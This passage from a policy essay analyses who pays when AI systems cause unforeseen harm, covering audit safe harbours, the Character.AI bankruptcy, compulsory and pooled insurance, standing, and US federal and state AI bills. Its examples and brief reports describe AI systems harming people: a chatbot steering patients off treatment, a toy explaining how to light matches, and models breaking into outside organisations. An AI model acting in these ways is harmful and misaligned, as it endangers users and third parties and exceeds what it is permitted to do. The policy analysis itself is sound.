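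Under joint liability, a developer might have to pay a small deployer's share of the damages, so it could refuse to supply small deployers, much as materials suppliers abandoned implant makers. Joint liability also doesn't help the victim if the developer isn't liable. If a court decided that the developer could not have foreseen the danger and was not negligent, the neighbour would have claims only against a housing company and a tenant who can't pay.

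## Safe harbours, insurance and companies that cannot pay

An injured person may go uncompensated because the law excuses the company responsible or because that company cannot pay. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets set conditions. By design, it can leave injured people uncompensated in return for something the public wants, such as an audit. Insurance is the usual remedy when a company cannot pay.

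### What an audit could count for in court

A court could treat a good audit as some evidence that the developer took care, and let the jury weigh it with the other evidence. It could also presume that an audited developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. Or the law could give the developer immunity from lawsuits by victims, except perhaps for something like fraud.

Suppose the United States is the setting for the case of the chatbot that turned out to be good at talking patients out of their treatment. An independent auditor examines the model in January and finds nothing wrong, because nobody tests what it says about medicines. In February a man stops taking his tablets and has a stroke.

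If the audit counts only as evidence, the man can show the jury what the auditor left out. If it creates a presumption of care, he can point to the same gap, but he has to prove that a careful developer would have filled it. He would lose if no reasonable test would have revealed the ability, as he would in an ordinary negligence claim. If the audit gives the developer immunity, the man gets nothing, however obvious the gap was.

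Victims of truly unforeseeable harm therefore lose little from a safe harbour where developers are liable only for negligence, because they would have recovered little compensation anyway. They lose much more under strict liability, because developers would otherwise have had to compensate them.

In other industries, American law already gives official approval varying weight as a defence. A manufacturer that meets a federal safety standard can usually cite this in its defence but may still lose. Texas presumes that a drug's warnings were adequate if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them. Michigan went furthest in 1995, when it barred most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from around the country. The Michigan law obstructed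 claims by patients there and defeated the state's own attempt to recover what it had spent on the drug. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

### The proposals for AI

An early version of California's S.B. 813, the bill on licensed verification bodies, gave certified developers a defence somewhere between a presumption and immunity, depending on what a victim could still prove in reply. A rule that only required a court to consider the certificate would protect developers much less and leave the man with the stroke a reasonable chance of winning.

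The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would give developers something close to immunity without requiring an audit. It would protect them from claims over an AI system's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents on how it tested the model and what it instructs the model to do. It would also have to tell professionals about the model's known limitations and keep all this information up to date. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or fraud.

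The man could still sue under the RISE Act, because he used the chatbot himself. If his doctor had instead asked the chatbot about his tablets and followed its advice, the developer would be immune. It would never have warned anyone about the problem, but a developer can't list a limitation it doesn't know about. The man could sue only the doctor, who may have been careful.

An Illinois bill has a similar weakness. It would excuse developers who publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, whether or not anyone outside the company has checked them.

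Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for auditors and safety researchers. They also want these to avoid "a liability gap". As worded, the safe harbors would not shield a developer from the man's claim, though they might make it harder for him to sue the auditor.

### Deep audits and unpaid victims

The argument for protecting developers is that they would give auditors more access if a thorough audit reduced their legal risk instead of adding to it. The public might then gain more from having flaws found than the victims of the remaining flaws lose.

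The argument against is that those victims pay for everyone else's benefit. How many of them there are depends on which audits qualify. Take the earlier example of a 10% chance of $50 million of harm, with a $2 million audit that finds 60% of flaws and a $200,000 review that finds 5%. Under strict liability, the developer's expected costs are as follows:

| Safe harbour | Thorough audit | Cheap review | No audit | Developer chooses | Expected harm left unpaid |
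|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $4.95 million | $5 million | Thorough audit | Nothing |
| Immunity after any audit | $2 million | $0.2 million | $5 million | Cheap review | $4.75 million |
| Immunity after a thorough audit only | $2 million | $4.95 million | $5 million | Thorough audit | $2 million |

Granting immunity after any audit is by far the worst of these options, because the developer buys the cheapest audit that qualifies. Limiting immunity to thorough audits prevents this if somebody can tell a thorough audit from a poor one. But the developer would have bought the thorough audit even without a safe harbour, so the victims lose $2 million with no benefit to the public.

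A safe harbour is more useful when audit records would raise damages so much that the developer skips the audit. The law could remove only the extra damages, for example by barring punitive damages against a developer that had a thorough audit and acted on the findings. The audit would then cost the developer $4 million in total, so the developer would go ahead with it, and victims would still receive full compensation.

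This limited protection seems the best of the designs for unforeseen harms. The man with the stroke would recover his medical costs and lost earnings if the developer was liable for them, but he couldn't use the audit to win punitive damages.

### A developer worth $10 million

All these figures depend on the developer being able to pay. A company or person is judgment-proof if they can't pay the damages a court might award. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who can't lose more than they own has too little reason to prevent a larger loss or to buy insurance against it.

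Suppose the developer in the example has only $10 million to pay damages. Without an audit, it has a 10% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $1 million. The thorough audit lowers the chance of an accident to 4% and the expected loss to $400,000, but it costs $2 million. The developer expects to pay $2.4 million with the audit and $1 million without it, so it doesn't audit, even under strict liability. The expected harm is still $5 million, and victims can expect to recover only a fifth of it.

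Under strict liability, the audit pays for itself only if the developer has at least $33 million to lose, because it cuts the chance of an accident by only six percentage points. Under negligence with a duty to test, the developer needs only $20 million, because a company that audits escapes liability altogether and so avoids the full 10% chance of having to pay. Strict liability is usually better at making companies look for unknown harms, but in this example negligence works better for companies worth between $20 million and $33 million. Neither rule makes the $10 million developer audit.

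Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof by putting a dangerous activity in a small company with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. They studied industries where workers exposed to hazards become ill years later. AI is similar in one way, because the company may be gone before anyone discovers the harm.

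### What happened at Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October while other families were still suing it. It had assets of between $50 million and $100 million. Five families, including Garcia's, settled, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the January settlement of several lawsuits included Google, which could afford to pay, and that the companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability.

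Lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August, so it might well have failed even if nobody had sued.

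The bankruptcy also made the company easier to sell. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026), which summarises a Wired investigation, reports that Disney asked Character.AI to file so that Disney could acquire some of the technology without the lawsuits. An American bankruptcy court can approve a sale "free and clear" of claims against the old owner, and Character.AI is seeking one, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The November contract with the main buyer, an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs, also requires the court to find, before the sale closes, that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

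If the court agrees, people with claims over old conversations will have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid for the platform at over $32 million and Disney's payment for a licence and other assets at $20 million. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That leaves at most about $45 million in cash for everyone the company owes, including its bankruptcy lawyers. The court was due to decide whether to approve the sales after a hearing on 7 and 8 December, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

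The remaining claimants don't yet know what they will get. The News International reported in December that the company still faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm. Filing for bankruptcy generally halts such lawsuits against the company, and injured people are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The October filings that Bot Mutiny read don't show how the company will treat these claims. If, hypothetically, $30 million were left to pay $200 million of claims of equal rank, each claimant would receive 15 cents on the dollar.

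The families may be able to recover more from Character.AI's founders and Google. They remain possible defendants because the Supreme Court held in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) that a bankruptcy plan can't release claims against anyone who isn't bankrupt unless the claimants consent. A family whose only possible defendant was Character.AI would be much worse off, and so would someone who discovers years from now that an old conversation harmed them.

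After families sued, Character.AI added messages directing users to mental health services and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Liability apparently changed the company's conduct while it still hoped to survive, so the case doesn't show that a shortage of money made it careless. Liability has been less effective at securing money for the people who were hurt.

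### Making developers buy insurance

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, as most countries require of drivers. Suppose the $10 million developer must have $50 million of cover before it releases a model. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $5 million without an audit and $2 million with one. The developer pays $4 million if it audits, including the price of the audit, and $5 million if it doesn't, so it audits. Victims also receive full compensation.

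The minimum cover has to be high enough that auditing saves the developer more than it costs. If the law required only $20 million of cover, the developer would save $1.2 million on its premium by auditing and reduce the risk to its own assets by another $600,000. The total of $1.8 million is less than the audit costs, so the developer would skip the audit.

Compulsory insurance could also put the developer out of business, since a company worth $10 million may be unable to spend $4 million on one model. That is a good result if the model isn't worth $4 million to anybody, but a bad one if the model is very useful to the public and earns its developer little, as free open-weight models often do.

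The insurer can base its premium on the audit only if it knows how good the audit is. Some insurers find out by inspecting customers themselves, as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has done since 1866, when boilers often exploded. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can do this better than governments because they collect data on accidents and lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer that passes a dangerous model may have to pay for the harm, unlike an auditor whose only income is the developer's fee.

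But an insurer cares only about harms its policy covers. It would have little reason to look for a flaw that might cause a $10 billion disaster if it had promised to pay no more than $50 million.

### Policies that exclude AI

Some insurers want the option of not covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. One of Berkley's proposed exclusions covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions for the time being. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, has offered insurers an optional clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

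These exclusions matter most for unforeseen harms. A standard liability policy covers accidents that the customer neither expected nor intended, and it doesn't have to list them. It should therefore cover a fire that starts because a talking toy bear explained how to light matches. With the new clause, a small toymaker could have no cover for the fire and no money to pay for the damage. Specialist AI policies may fill part of the gap, but a policy that lists the failures it covers could leave out one that nobody had thought of.

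Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, whether by granting or refusing them. They also want governments that buy from leading AI developers to require explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the paper's many contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, though contributors don't necessarily agree with every recommendation. The advice is still reasonable, because a deployer that doesn't know whether it has cover can't judge how much testing it needs.

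Besides the shortage of data, insurers have good reason to be cautious because many customers could claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 toymakers, each with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the toys use the same model and the harm would come from a single flaw in it, the insurer instead faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer now needs 50 times as much in reserve. General-purpose models make such losses more likely because thousands of products share each one.

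### The nuclear model

American nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the largest conceivable accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as since amended, divides the cost into layers:

1. The operator of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments.
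3. Above the total, roughly $16 billion, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress has undertaken to consider what further help victims need.

The insurance pays out no matter which company was at fault, including the plant's suppliers, so victims don't have to work out who made the mistake. In a serious accident, operators also give up several defences, including the argument that they were careful.

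Nuclear operators have a reason to watch one another, because each would have to pay for another's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings affect the price of some of their insurance. AI developers who pooled their liability might also want to know whether their rivals had tested for hidden abilities, though they would be reluctant to let rivals see their own models.

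Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that developers of the most advanced AI be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to insure against these events, and nobody else would be liable for them. Trout, one of the two contributors from the AI Underwriting Company, expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation.

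A similar pool would be harder to fund in AI because fewer companies would share the cost. The nuclear pool spreads its second layer over more than 90 reactors. Raising $16 billion from the six companies that signed the White House accord would require about $2.7 billion from each. The largest could afford that, but a start-up could not.

A cap also brings back part of the judgment-proof problem. If a model caused $1 trillion of harm, a $16 billion pool would leave victims or taxpayers to bear the other $984 billion, and developers would have no financial reason to care about that part. This is tolerable in nuclear law partly because regulators also license and inspect every plant.

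The pool would also need to define the accidents it covers. A release of radiation is fairly easy to recognise, but a large number of strokes among people who talked to a chatbot would be much harder to connect with one another, and a definition limited to cyberattacks and weapons would leave them out. Making the developer the only liable party would remove a deployer's legal reason to test its product, and in Kumma's case such testing was the easiest way to find the fault.

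### Whether insurers reduce risk

Insurers can reduce accidents when they know what causes them. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks at petrol stations. Michigan had run a public fund that charged owners the same fee regardless of how likely their tanks were to leak. When the fund closed to new claims in 1995, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Leaks fell by over 20% compared with states that kept their public funds.

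The insurers in Michigan knew that old tanks with a single wall leak more than new ones with two. Computer security is a closer comparison with AI, since the technology changes quickly, one flaw can affect thousands of companies, and attackers adapt, but the evidence there is less encouraging. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) examined policies filed with American state regulators and found that some insurers had little data of their own and based their prices on competitors' prices or on estimates. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than governments had hoped.

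After ransomware attacks began costing insurers heavily in about 2019, many insurers raised their prices and refused customers who lacked basic protections, such as two-step login. This probably improved security at many companies, but no study has cleanly separated the insurers' influence from the effect of fear of the attacks.

Lawyers have made it harder for insurers to learn from data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a full report, in case it ends up in court, so neither the company nor its insurer learns exactly what went wrong. Legal privilege for AI audits could have the same effect unless insurers are allowed to read the findings.

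An AI insurer has even less information than a cyber insurer had in 2019, and insurers learn mostly from claims. After the first few fires, insurers could require every toymaker they cover to test its toys with questions about matches, probably sooner than a legislature could. They are much less likely to prevent the first fire, and if their policies exclude AI, they have no reason to prevent later ones.

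## Who may sue and who may enforce

Even a fully insured developer pays nothing until somebody brings a claim against it. The claimant needs standing, which is the legal right to bring a claim or to act in a regulatory process. When nobody foresaw a harm, the people with standing may not know they have it, and sometimes nobody has it.

### Harms without a claimant

To sue in an American federal court, a claimant must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant probably caused it, and that the court can remedy it. The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts,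 because nobody had seen the error in the other 6,332 files.

Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example urges 8,000 people to stop their treatment, and 40 of them stop taking their tablets and fall ill. Those 40 have a claim for damages, but some will blame bad luck for their illness. The other 7,960 were exposed to the same defect but probably have no claim.

A victim can also be unaware of the injury itself. For example, two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into could not have sued if Anthropic had kept quiet.

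Other losses are too small for each victim to sue over, even when the total is large, as when bad tax advice from a model costs ten million people $20 each, or $200 million in all. A class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Companies can often block one by putting an arbitration clause in their terms of service, which the Supreme Court allowed in *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011). Such a clause generally doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it, such as a neighbour whose house burns down.

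A legislature could let anybody sue on the public's behalf. California's unfair competition law once allowed this, but lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches. In 2004 the state's voters limited private claims under the law to people who had lost money or property.

### Public enforcers and consumer groups

A state attorney general can enforce state law without having been harmed, and can usually demand documents before suing. In its case against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, for example, California seeks civil penalties and orders to stop the danger, so the case could change how OpenAI runs its tests. Any penalties would go to the state, however, not to Hugging Face. Attorneys general also have limited staff and most are elected, so they may prefer cases that voters care about.

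In the EU, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if nobody has been injured. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, and companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer. None of this compensates the person who complains.

Approved consumer groups can fill part of that gap under the EU's Representative Actions Directive. They can sue companies that break any of the EU laws it lists, including the AI Act, and can seek compensation for consumers or an order to stop. To get an order, a group doesn't have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was careless. It does have to show a breach of one of the listed laws, so an unforeseen harm isn't enough by itself. The directive protects only consumers, which leaves out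 a company like Hugging Face.

### The three state laws and the AI LEAD Act

Private individuals have almost no role in enforcing the American state laws on advanced models. The state-law fines below come mainly from the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Can an injured person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No, though employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers |
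| New York, RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | State attorney general | $3 million for later violations | No |
| AI LEAD Act (a bill) | US and state attorneys general, individuals and classes | Not fixed in the bill, and only the US attorney general can seek civil penalties | Yes, for damages |

These fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about half an hour, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. Future of Privacy Forum notes that prosecutors might be able to punish several violations on the same day, which could raise the total. An injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and may be able to use a breach of the state law as evidence of carelessness.

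The US Senate's AI LEAD Act would be much more useful to victims who discover the cause of their injury late. They would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. Someone who learns in 2031 that a chatbot's hidden ability contributed to a stroke in 2027 could still sue. For children, the four years would not start until they turned 18. The bill also counts financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress as harm, so it would fill much of what Ramakrishnan calls the remedial black hole.

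The bill is less clear about whether businesses may sue. It defines a claimant as any "person", including a company, and one heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer". But the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face is none of these. Congress could resolve this by adding one word to that section.

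Congress also cannot give everyone a right to sue in federal court. Under *TransUnion*, the 7,960 people whom the chatbot failed to persuade would still have no concrete injury. The US attorney general could sue for civil penalties without such an injury, which is probably the bill's best way to address harms that have no claimant.

### The administration's reliance on liability

The Trump administration has so far preferred existing law to new rules. Eastland reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, shares Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view, and that President Trump wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough for that.

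Liability also depends on victims knowing what happened. The White House's AI task force partly addressed this on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed another breach. It declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and fix the damage, or face unspecified consequences.

The statement named no deadline, but some state laws do. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Those reports go to officials, and victims may never see them. A duty to tell victims directly would strengthen liability more, because they are the ones who can sue for damages.

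The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than the task force. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating the two companies. Two weeks later, the FTC sent both of them formal demands for documents, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make executives testify.

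The FTC is one of the few American bodies that can already investigate a developer before anyone is hurt. It can act against a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury, or against a misleading claim that matters to customers, such as a false statement that a developer has tested its model for children. But it usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to win refunds for consumers. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

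### Which bills would override state law

Congress is considering several proposals that would replace some state AI laws with federal ones. The most important question for victims is whether they could still sue in tort.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | State tort claims |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft, June | Laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, for three years | Expressly kept |
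| FRONTIER Act, the July revision of that draft | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date | Probably kept, but not mentioned |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | State AI laws, according to press reports | Unknown, since negotiators had published no text by mid-September |
| Senator Blackburn's draft, March | Laws that conflict with certain parts of it | Expressly kept |

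The June draft would have preserved "common law remedies", according to a summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Common law is the body of rules that judges have developed case by case, including most of negligence law. The draft still drew objections. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" because states have often acted when Congress has not.

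Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) narrows the override to three subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The bill protects generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence, but it no longer mentions the common law. It also bars any state "requirement" that imposes new duties on developers in those subjects. That word could threaten negligence claims, because in *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court read "requirement" in another statute to include common-law duties, and so threw out a patient's claims over a federally approved catheter that had burst.

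A claim that a developer carelessly trained its model would probably survive the FRONTIER Act. A claim that the developer should have hired an independent auditor to look for unknown abilities is less likely to survive, because accepting it would arguably create a new state duty about auditing. Congress should restore the June draft's wording, because negligence law would have to develop that kind of duty to make developers search for unforeseen harms.

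Senator Blackburn's draft would preserve generally applicable law, "such as a body of common law", according to Barnes & Thornburg. Such a clause does not protect every common-law claim. Despite a similar clause in *Geier v American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the claim conflicted with a federal policy of letting manufacturers choose among safety devices.

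Less is known about the Senate proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes talks among Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The proposal would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a model it considered unsafe. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, thought this bill was the most likely to advance in 2026 but expected difficult negotiations.

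The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. But they could not start a case while the US attorney general had one pending over the same violation, and a later federal case would put theirs on hold. State laws could also stop applying before their federal replacements are ready. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, wants the state laws to stay in force until then.

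None of these proposals has become law. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced another proposal (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A new Congress begins in January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Investigating before anyone is hurt

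If nobody can sue over a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, the law could let someone start an investigation instead. An auditor is an obvious candidate, because it may be the only outsider who knows about the danger.

The FRONTIER Act would give auditors much of this power at developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to retain a licensed auditor, with duties that don't end when it signs its report:

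- If a model shows new abilities that undo an earlier favourable finding, the auditor must tell the government within seven days.
- If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
- The Secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary view, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full written finding.

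The government could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Senate negotiators have discussed a milder power that would let the Secretary ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

The EU already has a version of this. The AI Act's scientific panel can send a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but the Commission doesn't have to investigate.

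The main objection is that there would be too many false alarms. Most of the problem reports that were checked in Liu and Yang's audits did not hold up, and a rival or political opponent could raise an alarm in bad faith. Staff may also be less frank with an auditor who can call in the government.

False alarms matter much less if an alarm only starts an investigation. Suppose that one alarm in 20 is real, that a real danger would cause $1 billion of harm, and that investigating costs $1 million. If the investigation would catch the danger in time, it prevents $50 million of harm on average, far more than it costs. Suspending the model for six weeks might cost the developer and its customers $200 million, so a suspension makes sense only if the chance of a real danger is above 20%. The law should therefore require little evidence to open an investigation and much more to stop a model.

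A bigger worry is that auditors would stay silent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start only once the auditor reaches a conclusion, so an auditor who wants to keep a client could avoid reaching one. The Act would also shield licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity may encourage firms to enter a risky business, but it removes one reason to speak up. Someone other than the auditor should also be able to start an investigation.

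In other industries, outsiders can raise a concern that a regulator must respond to. Anyone can petition the US car safety regulator to investigate a suspected defect, and it must accept or refuse within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. In Britain, certain consumer groups can file a "super-complaint", which the competition authority must answer within 90 days. Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with legal and money problems, used this power in 2005 to complain about insurance that banks sold with their loans. Banks eventually repaid customers more than £38 billion. Many of those customers had not known they had been mistreated, but the charity had seen enough cases to recognise a pattern.

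A similar power would suit harms like Kumma's, which fall far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. PIRG had no injury to sue over when it found the bear's faults. With a right to petition, it could have asked a regulator to check every toy that used the same model, and the regulator would have had to reply.
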